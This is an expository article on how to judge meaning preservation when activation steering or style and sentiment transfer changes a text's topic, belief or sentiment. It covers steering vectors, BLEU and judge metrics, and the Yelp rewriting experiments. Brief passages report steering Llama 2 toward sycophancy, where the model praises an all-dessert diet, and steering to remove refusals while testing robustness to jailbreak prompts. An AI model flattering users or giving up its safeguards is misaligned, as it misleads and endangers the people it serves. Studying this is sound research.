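# Defining Meaning Preservation When Steering Changes a Language Model's Topic, Belief or Goal

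## Steering a language model and the rule that meaning should stay the same

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Steering changes these activations while the model writes, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. This can make the text more flattering, more negative, or more focused on a topic such as weddings.

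Researchers tend to judge these methods by whether the output gains the property they wanted, called the target, and otherwise means what it would have meant without steering. The second requirement comes from work on style, where it makes sense because a polite version of a rude email should carry the same message. But people also steer models toward topics, beliefs and goals, and a text with a new topic can't carry the same message as the old one. Presumably something should still stay the same, though it's much less obvious what.

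### The difference of means

The simplest well-tested way to get a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the other showing its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, ending the prompt once with each answer's letter, and recorded the activations at that letter in one layer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two recordings over many questions. Since the two prompts in a pair differ by a single letter, most of the activation unrelated to the behaviour should cancel out.

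In the notation of Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the vector for layer $l$ is

$$\mathbf{s}^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}^l(x_i^+) - \mathbf{a}^l(x_i^-)\right]$$

where $x_i^+$ is an example with the target, $x_i^-$ is its partner without it, and $\mathbf{a}^l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$. During generation they add $\lambda\mathbf{s}^l$ to that layer. The number $\lambda$ is the steering strength. At zero the model behaves as usual, and a negative value pushes it away from the target.

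In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert for all meals. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 replied that this was a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned the sugar and fat. Both replies are fluent and address the question, but they give opposite advice. Much larger strengths degraded the text, so the researchers kept to a moderate range.

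*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an earlier version of the method that needed only one pair of prompts, in this case the word "weddings" and a blank. The experimenters added the resulting vector while a model continued the phrase "I went up to my friend and said", then counted the wedding-related words in 200 continuations. The phrase breaks off before the speaker has said anything, so it would have been odd to ask whether the continuations preserved its meaning.

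How well the vector isolates the target depends on the examples. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the target, and the vector can pick up those differences too. This may cause some of steering's unwanted effects. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts this method as the simpler and well-supported choice.

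Fine-tuning and prompting are older alternatives to steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three methods by what they modify: fine-tuning changes the model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations. All three can be used toward the same target, and they can be combined. Panickssery and colleagues measured how much probability the larger of their two models gave to "corrigible" answers, those in which an AI accepts changes to itself. The average was 0.57 for the unmodified model, 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for such answers, 0.83 with a steering vector, and 0.93 with both. On the sycophancy questions, though, the vector didn't help, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

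The most systematic comparison so far favours prompting over activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including fine-tuning and prompting, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method expressed the target more strongly than the best prompting method without also doing more damage elsewhere, based on an equal-weight average of eleven measures of damage. That average is useful only if it measures the right kinds of damage, and someone has to decide what those are whichever method produced the text.

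### Three criteria from text style transfer

Much of that idea comes from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping the content that doesn't depend on style. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, give the example of rewriting "Shut up! the video is starting!" as "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly." They also list changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious", although researchers dispute whether sentiment counts as style.

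A good rewrite changes the style, keeps the content and reads like natural text. Mir, Felbo and colleagues called these criteria style transfer intensity, content preservation and naturalness in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019), and later work has mostly kept them under slightly different names. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) defines content preservation as the degree to which an output retains the content of the input. More generally, it is the degree to which an output retains the content of its baseline, meaning whatever we compare the output with. In style transfer, the baseline is the source text.

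Three kinds of tool give content preservation a number:

- Word overlap, most often BLEU, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the comparison text, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.
- Embedding similarity turns each text into a vector with a model trained for the purpose, and measures how closely the two vectors point the same way.
- A language-model judge reads both texts and grades the output according to written instructions.

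BLEU was developed for machine translation, where the comparison text is a professional human translation (Papineni, 2002). Style transfer researchers seldom have a professional rewrite, so they often compute BLEU against the source. *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024) has a typical scale for graders, which runs from 1, where the original meaning is lost, to 5, where it is fully retained. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings in English, Hindi and Bengali, and found that newer metrics and model judges gave better insight than established metrics. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) still tests established metrics, newer metrics and model judges side by side.

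Steering research has adopted the whole scheme when its targets are styles. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, steer a model to rewrite a text in the style of a particular author, given a sample of that author's writing. They score how well the style matches, and they score meaning partly by embedding similarity to the source. Their method reached a similarity of 0.821 on Reddit posts with one of the two models they steered. They also check for phrases copied from the author's sample, since a model can appear to match the style by copying the author's words. Testing whether the meaning stays the same suits this task, because writing like someone else doesn't require saying something different.

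### Efficacy and specificity

A second pair of terms, efficacy and specificity, comes from research on editing facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a language model's weights so that it would place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. In one of their tests, efficacy was the edited model's accuracy on the new fact, and specificity was its accuracy on an unrelated fact.

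Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, carry both terms over to steering. Efficacy is whether the intervention alters the target property. Specificity, which other authors call locality, is whether it alters *only* that property. They go on to divide specificity by what the steering might have harmed. Suppose the target is a model that no longer refuses harmless requests. It should still write fluently and do arithmetic (general specificity), it should still refuse harmful requests (control specificity), and it should go on refusing them when someone wraps the request in a prompt built to get past its safeguards (robust specificity). For each of these they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's:

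$$\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$$

Specificity is a property of a model, while content preservation is a property of a text. If a model has been edited to give a new location for the Space Needle, its answer to that question keeps nothing of the old one, so its content preservation there is zero. Its specificity may still be perfect, provided that it still gives the right location for everything else. A method can therefore fail one test and pass the other on the same output, and a low preservation score doesn't by itself mean that the method did anything wrong.

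### Why no output can satisfy both demands

Here is a sentence that a model might write for a tourist:

> The number 12 bus is your best bet for the museum, it's quicker than driving.

And here it is rewritten toward four different targets.

- More formal: "To reach the museum, the most suitable option is the number 12 bus, which takes less time than travelling by car."
- About another topic, weddings: "The museum is your best bet for the wedding, it's cheaper than a hotel."
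- Asserting the opposite belief about speed: "Driving is your best bet for the museum, it's quicker than the number 12 bus."
- Serving another goal, to spend as little as possible: "Walking is your best bet for the museum, it's free."

The formal version makes the same claims as the original. The others don't, and they couldn't do so and still hit their targets.

To make that exact, one needs a test for when two texts mean the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use a strict one: two texts mean the same if and only if each entails the other in the given context. Let $b$ be the baseline and $y$ the output, and write $b \models y$ for "$b$ entails $y$". Then:

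1. Full marks for preservation require $b \models y$ and $y \models b$.
2. The target requires at least one claim $t$ that the baseline doesn't make, so full marks for efficacy require $y \models t$, while $b \not\models t$.
3. Suppose some output gets full marks on both. Then $b \models y$ and $y \models t$, and therefore $b \models t$, which contradicts step 2.

So no method can produce such an output. Mukherjee and Dušek describe a trade-off that looks similar, in which content scores fall as style accuracy rises, and they attribute it to style and content being entangled. A better method might reduce that trade-off, but it can't remove the contradiction in step 3.

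The proof depends on a strict definition, which requires that $y$ add nothing to $b$. A weaker definition would require only that $y$ lose nothing. A model steered toward weddings could then meet it by writing the original sentence about the bus and adding a remark about the museum's wedding packages. This would not work for the reversed belief, because the output would have to say both that the bus is quicker and that driving is.

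Ordinary readers also apply a looser standard than the definition. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which annotators found entailment in only one direction for 28% of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, and no entailment for another 8%. Such readers might well accept a small added claim. But none of the paraphrase pairs contradicted each other. So reversing a belief conflicts with the rule that meaning should stay the same even by everyday standards, whereas for a change of topic the conflict becomes a matter of degree. One new claim in a long text may lower the score by a fraction of a point, and a paragraph entirely about weddings will remove most of it.

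The basic tools can also rank the rewrites in the wrong order. The sentence with the opposite belief uses the same 15 words as the original and keeps 12 of its 14 pairs of neighbouring words. The formal version shares only 8 of its 21 words and 4 of its 20 pairs with the original. BLEU is calculated from counts like these, so it would score the contradiction far higher than the faithful rewrite. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, point out that similarity scores in general don't take the request into account, so they can't be used to distinguish a requested change from a mistake.

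### Four questions to ask instead

When steering targets a topic, a belief or a goal, asking whether the whole meaning stayed the same makes little sense. Four narrower questions still make sense: what had to change, what else had to change with it, what should have stayed the same, and what the output was compared with.

For the reversed belief, the first two changes are easy to judge. The claim about speed had to change because that was the request. The recommendation had to change too, because it would make no sense to call driving quicker and then recommend the bus for its speed. A further change that the requested change logically or causally requires is called a ripple effect, and it should not count against the method.

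The destination, however, should have stayed the museum, and the tone should have stayed chatty. If the rewrite had sent the tourist to the zoo, that would have been a side effect, a change that was neither requested nor required. The version with the cheap route leaves out the fact that the bus is quicker than driving, which no longer matters to somebody who is saving money. But the fact is still true, and if the steered model denied it when asked, the steering would have changed a belief along with the goal.

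When steering changes the topic to weddings, it's hard to say what should have stayed the same. The steered reply keeps the museum and the tone but is useless to a tourist who wanted directions. If the instruction was to write about weddings, that isn't a defect, but if it was to answer the tourist and bring in weddings somehow, the reply does only half of what was asked. The steering vector could be the same in both cases, so we can't judge the reply without knowing the instruction.

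The last question, about the baseline, is easy to overlook because each line of research habitually uses its own. Tran and colleagues compare a rewrite with its source text, Goyal and Daumé compare a steered model with the unsteered one, and Meng and colleagues check an unrelated fact against the correct answer. The same output can be judged differently depending on the baseline. Suppose the number 12 bus stopped serving the museum last year, but the unsteered reply still mentions it. A steered reply that leaves out the bus has lost content compared with the unsteered reply, but it is more accurate when checked against a correct reference answer.

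## Sentiment transfer: turning a bad review into a good one

Sentiment transfer is the task of rewriting a text so that it expresses the opposite opinion but otherwise stays the same. Researchers usually work with reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses, because the ratings already sort the reviews into positive and negative ones. According to *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, it was the most popular task in text style transfer. It was also the first task in which the instruction to preserve content became hard to follow, because a complaint about slow service gives readers information about the restaurant, and a positive version has to change that information.

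### Delete, Retrieve, Generate

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, trained on 270,000 positive and 180,000 negative sentences from Yelp, without any pairs showing the same review in both versions. They relied instead on the observation that a few phrases usually express the sentiment. In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" does, so replacing that word is enough to make the sentence negative.

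Their method has three steps, described here for a negative review.

1. **Delete.** For every phrase $u$ of up to four words, the program compares how often it occurs in the negative sentences $\mathcal{D}_{neg}$ and in the positive ones $\mathcal{D}_{pos}$:

$$s(u, neg) = \frac{\text{count}(u, \mathcal{D}_{neg}) + 1}{\text{count}(u, \mathcal{D}_{pos}) + 1}$$

On Yelp, a phrase counted as a marker of negative sentiment if it scored above 15. A phrase that occurs 79 times in negative sentences and 3 times in positive ones scores (79 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 20, so the program deletes it and treats all the remaining words as content.

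2. **Retrieve.** The program looks for a positive sentence whose own remaining words resemble those of the review. These words are a good guide to what belongs in the gap. After "The chicken was", for instance, a word about taste is likelier than a word about manners.

3. **Generate.** A recurrent neural network, a common kind of text model at the time, reads the remaining words together with the positive markers from the retrieved sentence, and writes a new sentence from both.

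The researchers had no paired examples, so they trained the network to rebuild each sentence from its own content and markers. They randomly altered some of the markers so that the network wouldn't just learn to stitch the pieces back together. They gave it markers of the opposite sentiment only during testing.

They called this version DeleteAndRetrieve and compared it with three simpler ones. RetrieveOnly returns the retrieved sentence unchanged. TemplateBased pastes the new markers into the gaps without a network. DeleteOnly skips retrieval and gives the network the target sentiment instead of new markers. The table shows what these methods, and an earlier one called StyleEmbedding, produced from the complaint "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service".

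| System | Rewrite of the complaint | Target sentiment | BLEU | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetrieveOnly | "i got a veggie hoagie that was massive and some grade a customer service" | 95.4% | 0.4 | 25% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service" | 88.7% | 8.4 | 29% |
| DeleteOnly | "we sit down and we got some great and quick service" | 85.7% | 7.5 | 24% |
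| TemplateBased | "… we got some the service is always great and even better service" | 81.7% | 11.8 | 21% |
| StyleEmbedding | "we sit down and we got some really slow and prices suck" | 8.7% | 11.8 | 9% |

The numbers cover Yelp reviews rewritten in both directions, from negative to positive and from positive to negative. "Target sentiment" is the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the requested sentiment. BLEU here compares the outputs with human rewrites. "Success" is the share of outputs, for a random sample of 400 test sentences, that human raters scored at least 4 out of 5 on each of grammar, sentiment and content.

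RetrieveOnly almost always gets the sentiment right because it copies a real positive sentence, but that sentence may be about a different subject. StyleEmbedding keeps most of the words but leaves the complaint in place. Li and colleagues could move a single system between these extremes by changing its deletion threshold, without retraining. At a lower threshold, the system deletes more phrases, which removes more of the old sentiment but also more of the rest of the sentence. They plotted the classifier's score against BLEU for three of their systems and found a clear trade-off.

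A current language model will reverse a review's sentiment in reply to a one-line request, so the method is obsolete, but its definition of success has outlasted it. Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023), in *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, aim to keep the "sentiment-independent" content, and they mask positive and negative words before measuring how much of that content remains.

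### What the raters took content to be

Li and colleagues define content as whatever doesn't depend on the sentiment, such as which properties of a restaurant the review discusses. Under this definition, "slow service" and "quick service" have the same content, since both are about the speed of the service.

Their raters seem to have accepted that a sentence could keep its content while its opinion was reversed. The researchers had also hired people to write a reversed version of every test sentence, and these human rewrites scored 4.5 out of 5 for content preservation on Yelp. The writers had been asked to express the opposite opinion, so they were presumably denying much of what the customers had written.

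BLEU compared outputs with the same human rewrites. An output that matched the human rewrite word for word and had the requested sentiment would get full marks on both measures. A better system could therefore avoid the trade-off, though it would do so by matching a text that contradicts the source.

*Rethinking Sentiment Style Transfer* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a customer complains that a store looks like a dump and that its management needs to change. One candidate rewrite reads "The store is good looking and management does not need to change." It denies both of the customer's claims, yet human raters gave it 5 out of 5 for content preservation. Another candidate, "The store is dump", repeats one of the claims and scored 1.3. These scores are reasonable if content means the things under discussion, because the second candidate leaves out the management,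 but absurd if content means what the customer claimed. Yu and colleagues criticize how researchers measure the results of sentiment transfer, but despite the paper's title, they don't object to treating sentiment as a style.

A positive version of a review about a store and its management should still be about the store and its management. This is a simple case of conditional preservation, which means judging content preservation only on what the requested change does not cover. But the name "content preservation" does not show how much the change covered. Someone who saw only the content score of 5 out of 5 would probably not guess that the customer's whole opinion of the store was gone.

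A word-by-word view of content also misses what has to change along with the sentiment. Suppose the review had read "The service was slow, so we didn't leave a tip." If only "slow" is changed to "quick", the review says the customer withheld a tip because the service was quick. The part about the tip has to change too, although it isn't on any list of negative words. A system that deletes only the markers will tend to miss this ripple effect.

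### The case for calling sentiment content

If a customer waited an hour for a meal, changing "slow service" to "quick service" turns a true statement into a false one. "Great service" doesn't mention speed, but most readers would take it to rule out an hour's wait. The positive and negative versions therefore make different claims about the same meal. Changing "the service was sluggish" to "the service took forever" alters the wording but keeps roughly the same claim. Only this second kind of change looks like a change of style in the ordinary sense.

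One could reply that some sentiment words add an attitude and hardly any facts. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* mentions work in the reverse direction, which kept the sentiment of a text and changed its content. In that work, a complaint about sunshine and having to wear sunscreen became a complaint about rain and having to bring an umbrella. If that is possible, then sentiment can presumably also be changed without changing the content. For example, "Ugh, it's sunny" and "Great, it's sunny" describe the same weather.

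That works for interjections, but reviews mostly contain words like "slow", "cold" and "bland", which are both complaints and descriptions. Even "awful" is hard to set aside, because people read reviews in large part for the customer's judgement.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, turned this into an argument about scoring. They consider a system that tries to maximise the sum of two scores, one for meaning and one for style, and the sentences "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy". Most people would say that these differ in meaning and share a style. Suppose we insist that sentiment is a style. Then there are two possibilities:

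- The style score depends on the meaning score. In that case there is no separate style to transfer.
- The two scores are independent. In that case "this place has candy" must contain all of the meaning, and "great" must be pure style.

They object that, under the second option, "this place has cotton candy" would count as having the same meaning as the sentence about great candy, but in a neutral style.

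The cotton candy example isn't entirely convincing, since a careful measure of meaning could exclude "great" and still detect "cotton". The dilemma is harder to avoid with "slow". Treating the word as pure style leaves the customer's wait out of the meaning score, but treating it as part of the meaning makes it impossible to reverse the sentiment without losing some of that meaning.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose that a style must be able to express any information that matters to the meaning. Formality meets this criterion because a reviewer can report slow service formally or informally, but sentiment does not, because a review changed to praise "great and quick service" no longer reports that the service was slow. They prefer to call the task sentiment transfer rather than style transfer. A year later, *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) observed that most papers still treated sentiment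 as a matter of style.

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) argue in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* that if style transfer preserves meaning, its outputs should be paraphrases of its inputs. They class changes of sentiment as "attribute transfer" and leave them out of their experiments, along with changes of gender and political leaning. Their own method first paraphrases a sentence to remove its style, then uses a second model trained to turn such paraphrases into, say, Shakespearean English. It's hard to see how this method could turn a complaint into praise without an error in one of the two steps, because a faithful paraphrase of a complaint is still a complaint.

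Changing the sentiment doesn't explain all of the lost meaning, though. Krishna and colleagues tested two leading systems on changing formality, which can be done without changing the meaning, and human judges accepted fewer than 25% of the outputs as paraphrases.

### The case for letting the data decide

Jin and colleagues distinguish two definitions of style. In the linguistic definition, style is how a text expresses its meaning. The data-driven definition compares two collections of text, and counts whatever varies between them as style and whatever stays constant as content. If one collection contains reviews with high ratings and the other contains reviews with low ratings, sentiment is the style. If one is about entertainment and the other is about politics, topic is the style.

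They adopt the data-driven definition for their survey, mainly because neural networks need many examples of a style to learn it, and researchers can find large collections of good and bad reviews far more easily than large collections of cheerful prose. They acknowledge that sentiment is more of a "content-related attribute", and their list of tasks puts it with topic and politics under "content preferences", apart from formality and politeness.

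This definition seems to accurately describe what people have built, but it sets almost no standard for preservation. If complaints about slow service appear only in the collection of negative reviews, they count as style, so a system that removes them counts as preserving the content no matter what it writes instead.

The data-driven definition also depends on which texts happen to be in the collection. Li and colleagues encountered this problem with Amazon reviews, where customers mostly praise some kinds of product and mostly criticise others. Their classifier had apparently learned to associate the products with the sentiment, and across systems its scores did not correlate with human ratings of sentiment (−0.04, against 0.99 on Yelp). Because the kind of product varies with sentiment in that collection, a strict reading of the definition would count it as partly style, even though someone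 who asks for a positive review of a phone case wants the product to stay the same.

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* takes a middle position. It arranges styles in a hierarchy, separating those that writers reveal unintentionally, such as their age, from those they choose. Chosen styles can have a target, as sentiment and sarcasm do, or no particular target, like formality. The paper puts asterisks on styles that could also count as content, because changing them loses a substantial amount of content.

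The survey agrees with Tikhonov and Yamshchikov about sentiment, but still calls it a "style" for convenience because so much research does. It leaves open whether emotion can change without changing the content, and one of its examples gives good reason to doubt that it can. In the original, a frightened driver "was going to knock down a pedestrian with my car", but in the joyful version the driver "wanted to" do it. This turns a near-accident into an intention, which is more than a change of tone.

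### Positive reframing

In *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) describe positive reframing, which gives a more positive view of the situation without contradicting the original text. Sentiment transfer would change their example of a negative review, "this was a bland dish," to "this was a tasty dish." A reframing could be "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one." The writer now sounds pleased with their own cooking, but a reader can still tell that the dish was disappointing.

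The reframed sentence suggests that the dish was bland, because there would otherwise be little reason to bring up the comparison. It doesn't entail this, since someone can make tastier dishes than one that is already good. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way, without strictly saying it.

The slow-service review shows how this standard differs from reversal. The first two rewrites are the outputs of DeleteOnly and DeleteAndRetrieve, and the other three are illustrations that follow strategies from Ziems and colleagues.

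| Rewrite of "we got some really slow and lazy service" | Could both be true? | Does the reader still learn of the slow service? |
|---|---|---|
| "we sit down and we got some great and quick service" | No | No |
| "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service" | Yes | No |
| "The service could have been quicker and more attentive." (neutralizing) | Yes | Yes, in milder terms |
| "The service was slow and careless, but we had plenty of time to talk." (optimism) | Yes | Yes |
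| "I'm a patient person, so I can cope with a wait like that." (self-affirmation) | Yes | By implicature |

The second row shows that avoiding contradiction isn't enough. DeleteAndRetrieve avoided contradicting the customer by no longer mentioning the speed of the service, but a sentence about the weather wouldn't contradict the customer either. The researchers therefore say the reframing should also support the underlying content of the original.

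The strict definition of sameness required $b \models y$ and $y \models b$, where $b$ is now the original and $y$ the rewrite. Reframing drops the first condition, because the new perspective (such as the time to talk) doesn't follow from the original. It weakens the second, because $y$ may convey $b$ by implicature instead of entailing it. It still requires $y \not\models \neg b$, meaning that the rewrite must not imply that the original is false, and sentiment reversal typically violates this requirement.

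Ziems and colleagues insist on it for a practical reason. They wanted to help people who are being hard on themselves, and they cite psychological research suggesting that fake positivity may do more harm than good. They collected tweets with the hashtag #stressed and had 204 crowdworkers reframe them, which gave 8,349 pairs of texts. The workers could choose among six strategies: those in the table, plus thankfulness, seeing a setback as a chance to grow, and remembering that bad times pass.

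The best model, a fine-tuned version of the text-to-text model BART that also received the strategy to use, scored 4.23 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 4.07 for positivity. The crowdworkers' own reframings scored 3.80 and 3.82. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because in a manual check of 100 of its outputs, 26% had barely changed the original, which is an easy way to preserve meaning, and 9% contradicted it. Raters were also lenient with poor matches, since reframings picked at random from other tweets still averaged 2.79 for meaning.

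In one of the contradictions, a student felt that a math class was "impossible to pass", and the model's rewrite called the class hard and added "but I know I can pass it". The researchers rightly count this as a failure, even though many friends would say something similar to cheer someone up.

Ziems and colleagues were more lenient about new claims. Another tweet wished that someone would hand over $1,000, because worrying about rent, bills and food money was the worst. In the model's version, which they present as a success, the writer resolves to manage money better. This doesn't contradict the original tweet, but the tweet never suggested that bad budgeting was the problem, and the writer may have had too little money. Requiring a rewrite not to contradict its source protects what the source says, but does little to stop the rewrite from adding claims that the source gives no reason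 to believe.

Later work has broadly kept this standard. In *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024) reward a model separately for positive sentiment and for preserving content, then choose among its candidate sentences partly by their similarity to the original.

### An older dispute about saying the same thing

Linguists argued about whether style can vary while meaning stays fixed long before anyone tried to automate changes of style. In *Sociolinguistic Patterns* (1972), William Labov assumed that it can. He wrote that social and stylistic variation presupposes that there are several ways of saying the same thing, with the same reference or truth value but different social significance. Hoenisch's *The Sociolinguistic Variable* gives essentially the same definition. In Labov's best-known example, some New Yorkers pronounced the "r" in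 "fourth floor" and others dropped it, but they all meant the same floor.

Beatriz Lavandera objected in "Where Does the Sociolinguistic Variable Stop?" (1978) that this works for sounds because a sound has no meaning of its own. Words and grammatical constructions do have meanings, so researchers can't assume that two of them, such as "They broke into the shop" and "The shop was broken into", say the same thing. She suggested the weaker requirement that such alternatives be comparable in function.

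Labov replied in the same year that the pair does say the same thing, if "meaning" refers only to the state of affairs a sentence describes. Suzanne Romaine answered both in 1981 and returned to the subject in 1984. She argued that agreement in truth value leaves out too much of what people mean when they choose one construction over another. An official who says "mistakes were made" instead of "we made mistakes" is probably avoiding saying who made them.

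Labov's narrow sense of meaning is enough to show that reversing sentiment changes meaning. "Slow service" and "quick service" describe different states of affairs, so they can't be two ways of saying the same thing. Lavandera's objection doesn't change this conclusion, because she doubts that even pairs much closer in meaning are equivalent.

Both reviews serve to rate the service, so they may meet her weaker requirement, but a customer who waited an hour can't choose freely between them, because one would be a lie. A speaker who drops an "r" could have pronounced it and told the same truth. Some researchers in style transfer have tried something like her requirement. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* reports that Prabhumoye and colleagues stopped requiring the content to stay the same and asked only that the rewrite keep the original's purpose.

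Romaine's argument matters more for reframing. "The service was slow, but we had plenty of time to talk" can be true of the same evening as the complaint, yet it mildly encourages other customers to come, while the complaint puts them off. A test based on truth alone would miss that difference. None of these linguists was asking what a text should keep when somebody deliberately changes its claims. Their dispute can therefore show that reversal isn't a change of style in Labov's sense, but it doesn't give us a standard for judging a reversal.

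The philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected the assumption they all shared, that style can be separated from content. In "The Status of Style" (1975), he argued that what a writer says can be part of the style. In his view, if one historian writes about battles and another about social change, they differ in style as well as subject. He defined style as the features of how a work functions as a symbol that are characteristic of its author, period, place or school, and some of these features concern what the work says. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts their separation of style from content.

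Probably the best argument for calling sentiment a style is that a critic who finds fault with every restaurant has a recognisable style, and the fault-finding is part of it. The argument applies less well to a single bad review, which may reflect only one bad evening. It also doesn't support the claim that sentiment transfer preserves content, because if a critic's complaints are part of the critic's style, changing the style changes what the critic said about the food.

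## Scoring rewrites by the changes nobody asked for

Anyone who asks for a positive version of a complaint wants some of its content to change, whether or not sentiment counts as a style. A fair score would penalise only the changes that weren't requested. Researchers have built such scores by comparing only the content that should stay the same, or by measuring several properties of the text and checking which ones changed. It's less clear that either approach works when the request is to change what the text claims.

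### Masking the words that have to change

BLEU lowers a rewrite's score for the changes that the task requires. Mir and colleagues therefore replaced every sentiment word with the same placeholder before comparing a rewrite with its source. To find these words, they trained a simple classifier to separate positive Yelp reviews from negative ones and listed the words that most affected its predictions, such as "horrible" and "mouthwatering".

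In one example, a system turned "the girls up front incompetent" into "the girls up front are amazing". Once a placeholder replaces "incompetent" and "amazing", the texts differ only by the word "are", so almost any similarity score will be high.

Masking also helped human raters agree. Raters who have to ignore sentiment must each decide which words express it, and they decide differently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.173 for full sentences to 0.297 for masked ones. That is still rather low on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

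The method assumes that one can tell sentiment words from content words, which Mir and colleagues admit is a simplification. The word "dog" is a description in "That is a man with a dog" and an insult in "That man is a dog", so a fixed list will misclassify one of them. Mir and colleagues kept their list short because masking a content word by mistake would hide what the score should measure.

With placeholders, the score also can't show whether a new word makes sense. Since "mouthwatering" is on the list, "the girls up front are mouthwatering" looks the same after masking as "the girls up front are amazing".

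Later results give little support to masking. Mukherjee and colleagues compared masked and unmasked scores with human ratings of sentiment transfers produced mostly by newer models such as GPT-3.5. In English, masking lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.21 for BLEU and from 0.54 to 0.36 for embedding similarity. It also lowered both correlations in Hindi and Bengali. This may be because newer models rephrase whole sentences, so masking a few words discards evidence without making the remaining words easier to compare.

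### Checking whether the request explains each word

Pauli and colleagues extended the idea from sentiment to any request. They argue that a score for content preservation must take the requested change as an input, along with the source and the output.

Their own formula doesn't need a list of words. It uses a small language model (a version of Llama 3 with 3 or 8 billion parameters) to estimate how likely each token of the output is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For an output of $n$ tokens, the score is

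$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\; p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\; p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

where each $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the source, the instruction and the output's earlier tokens. Only the highest of the three counts, so a token lowers the score substantially only if it's unlikely under every instruction.

Suppose the source is "The service was slow" and the request is to make it more positive. In the output "The service was quick", the first three words are very likely under an instruction to repeat the source. "Quick" is unlikely under instructions to repeat or paraphrase, but fairly likely under the instruction to make the text more positive. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the four words, $C$ is about −0.38. If the output is instead "The parking was quick", and the highest probability any instruction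 gives "parking" is 0.001, $C$ falls to about −2.08.

An exact copy of the source also gets a high score, because each word is likely when it repeats the source. Pauli and colleagues intended this, since an unchanged text has kept its content, and they use a separate formula to measure how far the style changed. But if the content score is used alone, the safest way to score well is to leave the source unchanged. Measuring style separately doesn't fully solve this. They mention an earlier criticism that one can game the usual evaluations by adding a few style words to an unchanged source.

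### Test items that separate similarity from accuracy

To compare measures, Pauli and colleagues built a set of 500 items in which similarity to the source is a poor indicator of quality. They paired two rewrites of each source sentence. One changes the style greatly and uses new wording but keeps the content. The other stays close to the original wording but swaps, omits or invents a piece of information.

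Of the 500 items, 100 were written by hand, half about sentiment and half about removing toxic language. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400, which involve making headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive or slang more formal. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the meaning unrelated to the request. They were told to count lost, invented or mixed-up facts as faults, "except where necessary to achieve the requested change".

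The table gives each measure's correlation with human ratings. BERTScore measures similarity using vectors for individual tokens. The judge is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that received the source, the rewrite and the requested style.

| Measure | Older system outputs, average of five datasets | New test set | Its sentiment items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
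| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Token formula (8B model) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Prompted judge (70B model) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On the sentiment items, BLEU ranked the rewrites in nearly the reverse of the order people did, while the judge mostly agreed with people. The researchers' own formula was the second-best measure on the whole set, but its result on sentiment was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

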